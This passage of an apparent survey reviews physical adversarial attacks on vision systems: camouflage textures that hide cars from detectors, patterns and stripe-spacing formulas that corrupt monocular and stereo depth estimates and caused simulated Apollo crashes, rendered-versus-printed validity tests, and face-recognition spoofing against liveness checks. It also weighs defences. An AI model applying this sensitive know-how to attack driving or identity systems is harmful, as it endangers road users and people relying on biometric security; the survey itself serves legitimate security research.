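*RenderBender* describes a cheaper option, a method called FPA that covers only a small area such as a door. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, the paper on FPA, varies the light, the material and the viewpoint during optimisation. A single sticker attracts less attention than a full wrap, but the coverage figures above suggest that it would also be less effective, and it can't work when the camera can't see it.

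*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) instead describes a method that edits photographs of vehicles directly. One version matches the car to its immediate surroundings, and the other draws on visual concepts from the wider scene. The paper reports that the camouflage is less noticeable than earlier designs and transfers to other detectors and to the physical world. But the method doesn't model the car's shape and material or changes in viewpoint, so it lacks much of what the methods from FCA to R-PGA were designed to achieve.

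### Defences for vehicle detectors

None of the four papers in the results table tests a defence. Suryanto and colleagues suggest adversarial training, in which the detector learns from correctly labelled camouflaged cars. *PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with its patterns makes detectors more robust. This is plausible, since training with ordinary snow made RAFT much less sensitive to optimised snow. A useful test would also need new patterns optimised against the retrained detector, because patches designed to get past the optical-flow filters undid much of the filters' benefit.

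Using a detector the attacker doesn't expect gives some protection. R-PGA's pattern, made for YOLOv3, lowered DINO's score by 17% and GLIP's by 28%, compared with 96% for YOLOv3. But an attacker with access to DINO could optimise against it directly, and these figures don't measure how well DINO would resist that. PGA's results with YOLOv5 suggest that covering the whole vehicle also reduces the protection.

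## False depth from textured vehicles

A driving system that detects the car ahead must also estimate how far away it is. Researchers have designed patterns that make this estimate wrong in both one-camera and two-camera systems.

### Learned cues and matched points

A single picture does not fix distance, because a toy car near the lens can look the same as a real car farther away. One-camera models resolve this with regularities they learned in training, such as the usual size of cars:

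distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the picture

If a camera's focal length is 721 pixels, a 1.5-metre-tall car that appears 54 pixels tall is 20 metres away. A network doesn't explicitly calculate depth this way, and it is hard to establish which cues it uses. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) points to colour, vertical position and shadows, and argues that these models depend too much on features that don't indicate depth. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) adds outlines, highlights and the place where an object meets the ground. It cites AdvRM, an attack that leaves the car unchanged and places a patch on the road, disguised as a road marking, because the models rely heavily on the road surface.

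Two cameras replace these guesses with geometry, using the formula given earlier (focal length × camera separation ÷ disparity). The cameras behind the KITTI street photographs have a focal length of about 721 pixels and sit about 0.54 metres apart, so a car 20 metres away has a disparity of

721 × 0.54 ÷ 20 = 19.5 pixels

If a pattern leads the software to match points only 8 pixels apart, the calculated distance is 721 × 0.54 ÷ 8, or 49 metres. The same disparity error changes the estimate more at long range. A disparity that is one pixel too low adds about 1 metre to the estimated distance of a car 20 metres away, but about 7 metres for a car 49 metres away.

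A repeating pattern can cause a false match of this kind. If stripes on the car are 11.5 pixels apart in the picture, a stripe in the left image fits its own counterpart at 19.5 pixels and the neighbouring stripe at 8. FlowNetC had the same trouble with striped discs. On a car 20 metres away, 11.5 pixels cover about 32 centimetres. For stripes s metres apart on a surface that faces the cameras, the false distance is

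true distance × 0.54 ÷ (0.54 − s)

With s = 0.32, the car appears about 2.5 times as far away as it is, whatever the range.

The correct match fits equally well, though, so the software may still choose it. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) inserted a patch with a plain repeated pattern into street pictures at 7 metres, and the stereo model RAFT-Stereo estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. When they left regular horizontal and vertical gaps between the repeated elements, the estimate rose to 14.1 metres. They then optimised the gaps and texture together, and report that the printed patch also misled an Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera.

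### Stickers and full textures against one camera

*Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses a sticker that covers a ninth of a car's rear. The optimiser starts with a patch over the whole rear and moves its four edges inwards until it reaches that size, so it also chooses where the sticker goes. A hard edge would give no gradient, as with overlapping triangles in a mesh renderer, so the edges fade out over a few pixels. A penalty keeps the pattern close to a picture of rust or dirt.

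The loss covers the whole car, not just the patch, and this choice mattered most. On Monodepth2, a widely used model from 2019, the mean error over the car was 8.47 metres with a loss limited to the patch and 14.95 metres with the whole-car loss. Letting the optimiser also choose the patch's position raised the error to 16.84 metres.

These errors come from 100 KITTI photographs, into which the researchers pasted the car at a distance of 7 metres. The error was 15.23 metres for a second model, Depthhints, and 6.31 for a third, Manydepth. Manydepth may have done better because it combines several successive frames, which give it some real geometry to work with. A sticker made for Monodepth2 also transferred poorly to Manydepth, causing an error of only 0.30 metres. Stickers transferred better between vehicles. One made for a black SUV caused an error of 12.84 metres on that SUV, 7.89 on a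 blue saloon and 9.66 on a grey truck.

In one comparison, making the sticker look much more like ordinary dirt weakened the attack. The depth error was 7.69 metres at the normal setting of the rust-and-dirt penalty and 1.44 metres with a penalty ten times as strong.

Cheng and colleagues then stuck the patch on a BMW X1 and followed the car at 7 to 10 metres, filming with an iPhone. They drove three routes, each once without the patch and once with it. Monodepth2's mean error rose from 0.64 to 7.77 metres. They also turned each depth map into a cloud of 3D points, like the output of a laser scanner, and ran a 3D detector on it. The detector found the BMW in 90.70% of 1,291 frames without the patch and in 5.16% of 1,278 frames with it.

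This is better evidence than photographs of a toy, since the car was full-size and both vehicles were moving. But the test covers about four minutes of driving with the sticker, one target car and one depth model, to which the researchers had full access. They didn't try an ordinary sticker of the same size. The 3D detector also relied only on the false depth. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that software could still find the car in the colour image, although its distance would remain wrong.

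The sticker works only from behind, whereas 3D2Fool, a texture by Zheng and colleagues, covers the whole vehicle. The optimiser adjusts a 128-by-128-pixel square, which the software tiles and then crops at random, so the pattern doesn't depend on the shape of a particular car. The table gives the errors in metres for cars in CARLA. On Monodepth2, the texture also caused mean errors of 15.07 metres on a bus, 14.11 on a truck and 8.37 on a pedestrian.

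| Depth model | Ordinary paint | Random colours | Optimised texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 1.25 | 3.07 | 12.75 |
| Depthhints | 1.12 | 2.83 | 10.31 |
| Manydepth | 0.82 | 1.09 | 6.78 |
| Robustdepth | 0.13 | 0.24 | 2.24 |

On average, the texture caused depth errors above 10 metres in only 49.6% of the car's pixels with Monodepth2 and 3.2% with Robustdepth, although Zheng and colleagues write that it makes the car vanish completely from the depth map. The cameras were 3 to 15 metres from the car, and the effect weakened beyond about 9 metres. Cheng and colleagues use stopping distances of 7 metres from 25 miles per hour and 35 metres from 55, so the texture worked best at ranges that matter mainly in slow traffic. The effect was slightly weaker in sun and rain. Fog increased the error, but Monodepth2 also does badly in fog without the texture.

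For the physical test, the researchers wrapped a 1:24 scale Tesla Model Y and took 300 photographs with a phone. Monodepth2's error was 10.21 metres outdoors and 10.67 indoors, compared with 1.05 and 1.22 for ordinary paint. The error can reach 10 metres on a toy because a one-camera depth model cannot tell a toy from a real car and returns the distance at which a full-size car would look that big. A scale model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a real car here, apart from the general limits of scale models.

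Robustdepth, from 2023, is the newest model in either paper, and a newer one appears only in a different kind of attack. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected an optimised light pattern onto a locker in a 1:12 model room. Depth Anything v2 (2024) then placed most of the locker at the depth of the wall, but the light is easy to notice and the projector has to stay on. An attack by He and colleagues requires only one visit to the victim's camera, to scratch its cover so that bright lights leave streaks. In driving pictures with simulated scratches, the streaks made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away.

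### Matching a car to its background in both views

An adversarial texture has to mislead stereo matching even though the two cameras record it from slightly different angles. With cameras 0.54 metres apart, the lines of sight to a car differ by about 1.5 degrees at 20 metres and about 6 degrees at 5 metres. The earlier patches were optimised without accounting for this difference, so the optimiser could find a pattern that no real pair of cameras would record.

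Zhao and colleagues start with a pair of KITTI photographs that contain a car and use software to estimate the car's position, size and heading in three dimensions. They then render a textured car in the same place from each camera's position and paste each image over the original car. During the optimisation, they randomly vary the lighting and some image noise, as in other attacks that average over many conditions.

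Their loss also differs from the one in 3D2Fool, which pushes the whole car towards infinite distance. In a street, that leaves a car-shaped hole in the depth map. The "merging" loss instead matches the car to whatever is beside it:

1. Take a narrow band of background around the car's outline and read its depth.
2. Find the points on the left and right of the outline where the depth is closest to the band's average, and divide the car into an upper and a lower part there.
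3. Minimise (upper car − upper background)² + (lower car − lower background)², where each term is an average depth.

Suppose a car is 20 metres away, the building behind its roof is 49 metres away, and the road beside its wheels is about 22 metres away. To match these depths, the roof's disparity must fall from 19.5 pixels to 8, while the lower part's disparity only has to fall to 17.7.

Both steps are necessary. With neither step, 69% of the car's pixels stood out from the background. The merging loss alone, with both images rendered from the left camera's viewpoint, reduced this to 67%. Rendering each image from its own camera's viewpoint, but with an ordinary hiding loss, reduced it to 41%. Both steps together reduced it to 6%.

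The next table shows results in CARLA for five stereo models. The first four results columns give the share of the car's pixels that stood out, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last column gives the share of simulated drives that ended in a collision with the textured car. PASM is an earlier stereo patch.

| Stereo model | Plain car | Random pattern | PASM patch | Optimised texture | Collisions |
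|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet (2018) | 63% | 68% | 48% | 6% | 74% |
| GA-Net (2019) | 64% | 68% | 41% | 7% | 69% |
| RAFT-Stereo (2021) | 79% | 79% | 50% | 8% | 62% |
| CREStereo (2022) | 68% | 68% | 43% | 7% | 70% |
| AnyStereo (2024) | 57% | 58% | 47% | 6% | 76% |

A random pattern did nothing to hide the car, so the whole effect comes from the optimisation. The optimised texture also worked at 15 to 20 metres, the farthest range compared, where 8% of the pixels stood out.

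The results show that the textured car's outline disappeared, but we can't convert them into an error in metres because the paper gives no unit for depth. A pixel counts as standing out if its depth differs from the background by more than 20. These values behave like disparity rather than metres, because a higher "depth" means closer in a companion test where the texture makes a car look nearer. But they don't fit disparity in pixels for KITTI's cameras either. A car 15 to 20 metres away would have a disparity of only 26 to 19.5 pixels, so hardly any of it could differ from the background by more than 20, yet the plain car stood out in 48% of its pixels at that range.

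With RAFT-Stereo, the share of pixels that stood out fell by 70 percentage points, although Zhao and colleagues report that the texture changed the estimated depth of only 57% of the car's pixels. This may be because the texture also changed the estimated depth of the background next to the car, which would reduce the contrast even where the car's estimated depth stayed the same.

A texture made for PSMNet transferred well, leaving 9% of the car's pixels standing out with GA-Net and 13% with RAFT-Stereo. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, got the opposite result for patches. They optimised patches against nine stereo models, including several newer than RAFT-Stereo, and tried each patch on the other eight. Transfer was poor for 85% to 100% of the 72 pairs, depending on which stage of the matching they attacked. A texture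 over the whole car may transfer better than a patch, as it did with detectors, but two target models are too few to settle this.

The same researchers then searched about 44,000 combinations of simple features, such as shape, brightness and repetition, instead of optimising pixels. The patterns that worked on many models had repeated blocks, many holes and sharp texture, which fits the explanation that false matches cause the errors. They tested these patches in CARLA and on a small ground vehicle with industrial stereo cameras. Even in low light, more than 40% of the patch's pixels could have a wrong disparity, compared with almost none for the optimised patches. A disparity counted as wrong if its error was above both 3 pixels and 5%, a fairly mild standard that a car 20 metres away would meet if it appeared at 24 metres.

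### The printed car and the simulated collisions

The only physical results for the stereo texture come from the 1:30 printed car. The share of pixels that stood out dropped sharply at different times of day, angles and distances. The smallest drop, from 40% to just under 10%, was at a listed distance of 24 metres.

Zhao and colleagues list distances of 12 and 24 metres without saying whether they scaled them up. They almost certainly did, because the printed car is about 6 centimetres wide and at a true distance of 12 metres would be less than 4 pixels wide in a KITTI-sized image. The phones were probably 40 and 80 centimetres away.

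A scale model suits stereo less well than it suits a single camera, because the space between the cameras should shrink by the same factor. To copy KITTI's 0.54 metres at 1:30, the lenses would have to be 1.8 centimetres apart. The researchers used two iPhone 14 Pro Max phones, each nearly 8 centimetres wide. They say that the phones emulate the KITTI arrangement but don't give the spacing. If the lenses were 8 centimetres apart and the focal length was again 721 pixels, the car at 40 centimetres would have a disparity of 144 pixels, while a real car at 12 metres has 32. To be fooled, the software would then need to make a much larger matching error than on the road, which would make the attack's success more impressive. But the software might also be easier to fool, because it might be working outside the range of disparities in its training data. The results for the printed car don't name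 the stereo model, so this can't be checked.

The collision rates come from a separate test, which ran Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in simulation. Apollo was therefore not tested on the printed car. In the paper's example, the simulated vehicle slowed down and changed lanes when the car ahead was plain. When the car ahead was textured, the vehicle kept its speed and lane and hit the car from behind.

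Collisions occurred in 62% to 76% of runs with the optimised texture, in 4% to 17% with the two earlier patches, and in none with a plain car or a random pattern. The planner test adds information beyond the pixel counts, because a wrong depth map doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. But the paper doesn't give the number of runs, and the researchers selected the scenes themselves. The differences between the five stereo models may be due to chance, but the gap between the texture and the patches is probably too wide for chance to explain.

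The rates also depend on which other sensors the vehicles used. Lidar times the return of its own laser pulses and radar uses radio echoes, so a printed pattern doesn't change either distance measurement, although dark ink can weaken a laser's return. Zhao and colleagues write that Apollo's planner received the results "after decision-level fusion", meaning the software had combined the conclusions of separate detection systems, but they don't list those systems. If they had included a working lidar, it should have detected the car straight ahead, and collisions in most runs would be surprising. The rates therefore seem to apply to vehicles that depend on cameras. Cheng and colleagues explicitly exclude lidar, radar and ultrasound from their scenario.

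Extra sensors don't rule out every attack. He and colleagues cite work that used 3D-printed objects against systems combining cameras with lidar. But those attacks require changing an object's shape, which none of the textures discussed here does.

### Defences for depth models

The clearest result about training comes from Robustdepth, whose training images include simulated bad weather. With the 3D2Fool texture, its mean error was less than a fifth of Monodepth2's. However, Zheng and colleagues measure error against the model's own estimate for a normal car, so a low error means that the model's output is steady, not necessarily that it is accurate. They also don't state whether they optimised a new texture for each model. They leave transfer between models to future work, which suggests that they did, but if the texture came from Monodepth2, Robustdepth's low error would partly reflect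 poor transfer.

Adversarial training would go further and include attacks in the training pictures. It normally requires the correct answer for each picture, but Monodepth2 and similar models learn without known distances. They check whether the depth they predict for one frame correctly reproduces another view of the same scene. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues called adversarial training for such models an open problem. In 2025, Xing and colleagues listed it among the existing defences for one-camera depth estimation, but said stereo models still lacked effective ones.

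Cheng and colleagues tried five input filters against the sticker, including JPEG compression, added noise and a network trained to clean up images. The sticker still caused depth errors of more than 5 metres with all of them except a median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours. The blur also made depth estimates for ordinary cars much less accurate.

A driving system could also compare the depth map with the size of the car in the picture. The car in the earlier example fills 54 pixels, so at 49 metres away it would have to be almost 3.7 metres tall, which is a good reason to distrust the depth. Cheng and colleagues used the same size formula to calculate the true distance of the BMW in their road test, so it is evidently accurate enough at short range. The check only works if the detector still draws a correct box around the car, and an attacker who knew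 about the check would have to find one pattern that misleads both the depth model and the detector.

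## Whether rendered results predict physical ones

Printing a texture and photographing it takes far longer than rendering it, so researchers do most of their testing on rendered images. The camouflage results give only a rough idea of how well rendered tests predict physical ones, because the photographed cars were in different places from the cars in CARLA and were viewed from different angles. A fairer comparison uses the same edit in a real scene and in a rendered copy of that scene, with the camera in the same position in both.

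### Printed patches photographed and rendered from matching positions

In May 2026, Yuan and Zhang published a comparison of this kind for flat patches. They used seven objects (three road signs, a binder, a book, an envelope and a laptop), with about 305 images of each, and followed the same steps every time:

1. Photograph the object from many sides without a patch and reconstruct the scene as a Gaussian splat.
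2. Choose one view, called the anchor, and optimise a patch that makes an image classifier give the object a chosen wrong label.
3. Add the patch to the splat.
4. Print the patch, stick it on the real object and photograph it from many positions.
5. Estimate the camera's position for each photograph and render the splat from there.

The third step is difficult because the attack specifies how the patch looks from the anchor only. Many arrangements of blobs, such as a coloured layer floating in front of the sign, would reproduce that view but look wrong from anywhere else. AdvScene keeps the object's existing surface blobs, changing only their colour and opacity, and adds small new ones for the patch's fine detail. It places the new blobs on a plane fitted to the front of the object and limits how far they can drift. It also renders the scene from other positions and penalises changes outside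 the patch.

Yuan and Zhang compared this with the usual shortcut of warping the patch to match the camera position and pasting it into a render of the clean scene. The table gives the share of pictures to which the classifier assigned the attacker's label.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
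| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

Overall, AdvScene's prediction was within one percentage point of the result measured in photographs, while pasting the patch gave a prediction 6.5 points too high. The gap was largest in close views from beyond 45 degrees, where the printed patch almost never worked but a pasted one can still appear front-on.

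The overall figures make both methods look more accurate than they are, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. With the eight groups weighted equally, AdvScene was wrong by about 6 points on average and the pasted patch by about 19. The pasted patch was closer in three groups, including both groups beyond 3 metres.

A steep angle also can't fully explain the failure at close range. Between 1 and 3 metres, the printed patch worked best at angles beyond 45 degrees. Perhaps the two groups contain different objects, such as books close up and road signs farther away. This is only a guess, because Yuan and Zhang group these results by distance and angle, not by object.

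### What the 99.3% agreement measures

Yuan and Zhang report that AdvScene was 99.30% consistent with the photographs. They calculate this as

consistency = 1 − |success rate in renders − success rate in photographs|

The consistency measure compares two averages, not individual pictures. If a patch worked only in photographs 1 to 50 of a set of 100 and only in renders 51 to 100, the consistency would be 100%, although no render matched its photograph. Given the overall rates in the table, anywhere from about 9% to 99.3% of pairs could have the same outcome. The breakdown by distance and angle makes the low end implausible, but the test doesn't show that a render can predict the result of a particular photograph.

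Rendered and physical results also agree less at longer range. For head-on views beyond 3 metres, AdvScene predicted a 42% success rate, but the rate in photographs was 25%. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. They therefore rely on the method only at near and medium distances. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 3 metres in about a fifth of a second, so that restriction excludes most of the distances that matter on a road.

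The matched test used only one model, the Vision Transformer classifier that Yuan and Zhang had optimised the patches against. The agreement may not extend to detectors, which also have to find the object. The method doesn't cover reshaped objects, and Yuan and Zhang leave changes in lighting, weather, motion blur and print quality to future work.

### Larger tests on rendered scenes

Yuan and Zhang then ran larger tests without photographs to check the results against. They used 59 scenes from CO3D, a public collection of objects filmed from many sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from driving recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo. For each scene, they varied nine camera settings, including height, distance and zoom, and made 2,457 renders. These tests included two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. For attacks meant to hide an object, they subtracted the misses that also occurred without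 the patch.

Patches meant to produce a particular wrong label worked well only near the anchor view, and their success dropped sharply as the camera moved around the object or away from it. Rolling the camera had less effect because the patch kept its size and shape. Patches meant to cause any wrong label or to hide the object worked over a wider range of views. Larger patches were generally more effective but still failed at some distances and angles.

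In the Waymo scenes, the results depended on which way the camera moved. A roadside sign is to one side of the car, so it can appear edge-on when the camera moves one way but not the other. The two detectors also failed in different parts of the same scene, so a test from a single position could make them look equally vulnerable when they aren't.

These driving results are less certain than they might seem from the matched test. Cars seldom pass within 3 metres of a sign, and the matched test included no detectors. Yuan and Zhang give the camera's distance as a multiple of the distance in the anchor view, so it is hard to tell how many driving renders fall within the range they checked.

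They also found that patches made without expectation over transformation hardly worked away from the anchor. Most of the technique's benefit came from varying rotation, scale and perspective, while varying only blur, noise and compression had almost no effect. Widening the variation beyond a certain point did not consistently improve results.

A penalty for unprintable colours made little difference, so it doesn't seem to weaken a patch much. But this test could hardly have shown a benefit, since nobody printed the patches. The weak result for blur has a similar problem because the renders didn't include motion blur.

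### Better rendering during the optimisation

Poor rendering during optimisation can also weaken an edit. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *UnDREAM*, argue that patches optimised outside a photorealistic simulator become less effective inside it, because the simulator adds lighting and material effects that were missing during optimisation. Their example is a patch that stops hiding a person once the simulator lights it properly. They also cite *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which used a differentiable renderer that ignores the patch's surroundings. But they don't measure how much effectiveness the patches lose.

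Their software connects Unreal Engine, the game engine behind CARLA, to the differentiable renderer Mitsuba. Unreal draws the picture and the detector processes it. The software then uses a copy of the object and camera in Mitsuba to calculate how to change the texture, and puts the result back into Unreal. In the simulator, this reduced classification accuracy from 100% to 33% with a limit of 50 on the colour changes, and to 9.5% with a limit of 255, presumably the full colour range. The results include no physical test and no comparison with textures made outside Unreal, so they show that the method can produce effective textures but not that the added realism helped.

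*ALLUDE* (2026) describes how some simulator tests make attacks look too strong. These tests calculate where a patch's corners should be in each frame and paste the patch there afterwards. An error of a couple of pixels can make the patch look very different from one frame to the next, which wouldn't happen with a printed patch.

*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest physical evidence about rendering quality. Its camouflage method, PAV-Camou, renders the street and the unpainted parts of a car with CARLA, and the painted parts with a simpler differentiable renderer. The method also adjusts the flat layout of the pattern so that the pattern stretches less on curved bodywork.

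They then made one texture without CARLA's pictures and another without the adjusted layout. They printed each texture, put it on a 1:20 model car and filmed the car on a turntable, both at car level and from 20 degrees above. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector found the car, so lower numbers mean better camouflage.

| Detector | Plain car | Full method | Without CARLA's pictures | Without the adjusted layout |
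|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.8 | 9.1 | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5 | 1.1 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| SSD | 84.1 | 70.5 | 77.3 | 81.8 |
| DETR | 80.7 | 20.5 | 39.8 | 47.7 |
| DINO | 58.0 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| DDQ | 78.4 | 14.8 | 28.4 | 23.9 |

Using CARLA's pictures made the printed camouflage more effective against all six detectors. When the camouflage was made without them, YOLOv3 found the camouflaged car more often than the plain one. But the simpler renderer drew the painted parts in both versions, so the benefit came from rendering the street, windows and tyres more realistically.

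The adjusted layout mattered about as much as CARLA's images, so an attacker might gain as much from fitting the print to the car as from improving the rendering.

All the percentages are multiples of 1/88, which suggests that each comes from only 88 frames. Neighbouring turntable frames also look much alike, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### A model car steered off course

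A wrong steering command in one frame may do little harm if the next frame corrects it. In 2023, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues tested the effect of such errors over whole drives in *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*. They trained a network to steer a small radio-controlled car around an indoor track using pictures from the car's camera, and built a NeRF of the room from 2,161 images.

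The researchers placed a cube at one corner of the track in the NeRF and optimised its colours to push the simulated car away from the centre line. The loss covered the whole drive, so they backpropagated from the car's path through the steering and the rendered images to the cube's colours. The attacks were sometimes very sensitive to the car's position, so they optimised for several starting points at once.

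They tested the patterns on the real car in two ways. In one, software pasted the pattern into the live camera feed where the cube would have been. In the other, a 27-inch monitor in the room displayed the pattern. The table gives the car's total deviation from the centre line over a drive. Without any pattern, the real car's total was 48.

| Test | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
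| Predicted in the NeRF | 34 | 157 |
| Real car, pattern pasted into the camera feed | 46 | 248 |
| Real car, pattern on a monitor | 47 | 76 |

The NeRF underestimated the effect of the pasted pattern and greatly overestimated the effect of the pattern shown on the monitor. Both tests used the same car in the same room, so the weaker result probably comes more from how the monitor and camera reproduced the pattern than from errors in the NeRF's copy of the room. The researchers also suspect the monitor.

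The monitor results had a standard deviation of 48, larger than the average increase of 28. Even so, the car sometimes left the track when the monitor showed an optimised pattern, but never when it showed a random one.

Another test used CARLA in place of the real world. The researchers built a NeRF of a CARLA junction, optimised two small cars and three fire hydrants in it, and transferred them back to CARLA. Only 28% to 45% of the extra deviation remained on the three routes they tried, so much of the effect disappeared even between two kinds of rendering.

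Retraining the network on these attacks made it resist them. The researchers then attacked a retrained network by searching for new object positions as well as new colours. On the right turn, the total deviation was 2,682 in the NeRF and 2,707 in CARLA, compared with 1,648 without the attack, so the attack lost none of its effect in CARLA. They conclude that attacks transfer better when they change positions as well as colours. This makes sense, since two renderers can easily show an object in different colours but should place it in the same position.

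### Rankings and success rates

Liu and colleagues also tested several older camouflage patterns in rendered images and on the model car. The next table gives the results for two detectors. The rendered columns show the attack success rate, and the printed columns show the share of frames in which the detector still found the car. If rendering predicted the physical results well, patterns with higher rendered figures would have lower printed ones.

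| Pattern | Faster R-CNN, rendered success | Faster R-CNN, printed car found | SSD, rendered success | SSD, printed car found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | None | 81.8% | None | 84.1% |
| Random | 28.0% | 81.8% | 22.3% | 95.5% |
| DAS | 28.4% | 77.3% | 38.0% | 87.5% |
| TPA | 31.1% | 73.9% | 45.0% | 85.2% |
| FCA | 41.0% | 68.2% | 32.0% | 87.5% |
| UPC | 42.8% | 70.5% | 41.6% | 80.7% |
| CAC | 54.3% | 61.4% | 44.5% | 85.2% |
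| PAV-Camou, natural-looking version | 76.8% | 64.8% | 85.4% | 84.1% |
| PAV-Camou | 89.8% | 9.1% | 87.2% | 70.5% |

For Faster R-CNN, the patterns rank in almost the same order in both tests, with two pairs of neighbours swapped. The rendered success rates are a much less reliable guide to the printed ones. The natural-looking pattern succeeded against SSD in 85.4% of rendered images, but SSD found the car with the printed pattern exactly as often as the plain car. The order was less consistent for the four detectors not in the table. Some older patterns may also have lost more of their effect in printing, because Liu and colleagues had to cut them out of printed renderings of the car.

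Rendered tests can rank attacks incorrectly if the camera stays still. *Tex3D* (2026) compared two ways to mislead models that control robots from camera images: flat patches and textures that cover an object. In simulation, the patch initially made the robot fail every task, but the failure rate fell to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object rotated. With the textures, the rate stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% under similar changes. In physical tests, the robot failed 40.8% to 50.8% of tasks with the patch and about 67% with the textures. The simulated tests therefore ranked the attacks correctly once the camera or object moved, but they still overestimated the failure rates for both.

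Colour and brightness also limit how well rendered results predict physical ones. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) tried to imitate printed patches digitally, but the imitations didn't reproduce the differences seen with real ones. It also found that a patch's effect depended heavily on its position in the scene, and that colours became less saturated in print.

Some of the disagreement may come from the physical tests. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises studies that show isolated successes without measuring where a patch fails. It proposes laboratory tests under controlled lighting, with life-sized cardboard figures and patches displayed on a screen. This makes the tests easier to repeat, but the model-car results suggest that a screen can change a pattern's effect too.

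Rendering is therefore most reliable for showing how a flat patch's effect changes as the camera moves at close range, as long as the patch is part of the reconstructed scene and the lighting stays the same. It can also help to choose the strongest of several textures if the test includes many viewpoints. It is much less reliable for predicting the success rate after printing, especially at longer distances or with a different detector. None of these studies compared matching renders and photographs of a full-size camouflaged car, so the accuracy of CARLA's success rates at normal driving distances is unknown.

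## Face recognition tested with rendered and printed faces

People who unlock a phone with their face hold it close and look straight at the camera. An attacker who wears a printed piece on the face therefore avoids most of the changes in distance and angle that weaken patches on road signs and cars. But many face recognition products also check whether a live person is in front of the camera, so the attacker has to pass the recognition and liveness tests at once.

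### Templates and thresholds

A face recognition model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding. The system stores one template for each enrolled person. When someone stands in front of the camera, it computes a new template b and compares it with the stored template a, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the lists treated as arrows. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a template had only two numbers and the stored one was (0.6, 0.8). A new photograph with the template (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, and a stranger's template of (0.96, −0.28) would score 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the first and reject the second.

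*Comprehensive Vulnerability Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems to Template Inversion Attacks* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2023) tested six published models whose templates have 512 numbers. For one of them, ArcFace, a similarity threshold of 0.24 accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people from LFW, a public set of photographs collected from the internet. Two random lists of 512 numbers rarely have a similarity above 0.1, so this threshold is stricter than it sounds.

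A stricter threshold increases false rejections much more for some models than for others. When the researchers reduced the false match rate on LFW from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the share of same-person pairs that ArcFace rejected rose only from 2.4% to 3.6%. For RepVGG, a weaker model, it rose from 22.8% to 41.9%. An operator with a weak model may therefore have to accept either more impostors or more rejected customers.

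### What liveness checks look for

Liveness checks, which specialists call presentation attack detection, look for signs that the camera is viewing a photograph, a screen or a mask. Slides from the identification research centre CITeR (2025) list three kinds:

- Passive checks examine the picture without asking for or triggering any reaction.
- Involuntary challenges trigger a response the person doesn't control, for example by shining random colours on the face or making the pupils change size.
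- Voluntary challenges ask the person to blink or smile at a certain moment, or to say random words.

Extra sensors help with all of these. A photograph or a tablet is flat, so a depth camera can easily tell it from a face. Example pictures in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) show that flat attacks also look wrong in infrared. According to Apple's 2017 security guide, quoted by CITeR, the iPhone X takes its 2D and depth images in a random order and projects a random pattern specific to the device. This is meant to stop both physical and digital fakes.

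A liveness check can miss an attack or reject a live person, so it has its own threshold and the same kind of trade-off.

### Likenesses and adversarial edits

A photograph or good mask of the victim can fool a face recognition system even if the model makes no mistake, because it looks like the victim. The masks and pictures that ID.me found in 2020 were likenesses of this kind. An adversarial edit instead makes the model match two faces that a person would see as different people.

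Adversarial edits and good likenesses call for different defences. A better recognition model may resist an adversarial edit, but it will probably accept a good likeness more readily than a poor model would. To stop a likeness from being accepted, the operator needs a liveness check, a guard or a second form of identification.

Of the three main studies with rendered faces, one uses adversarial edits, one uses likenesses, and the third, by Yang and colleagues, uses printed pieces that are a mixture of the two.

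### Altered photographs rendered on 3D objects

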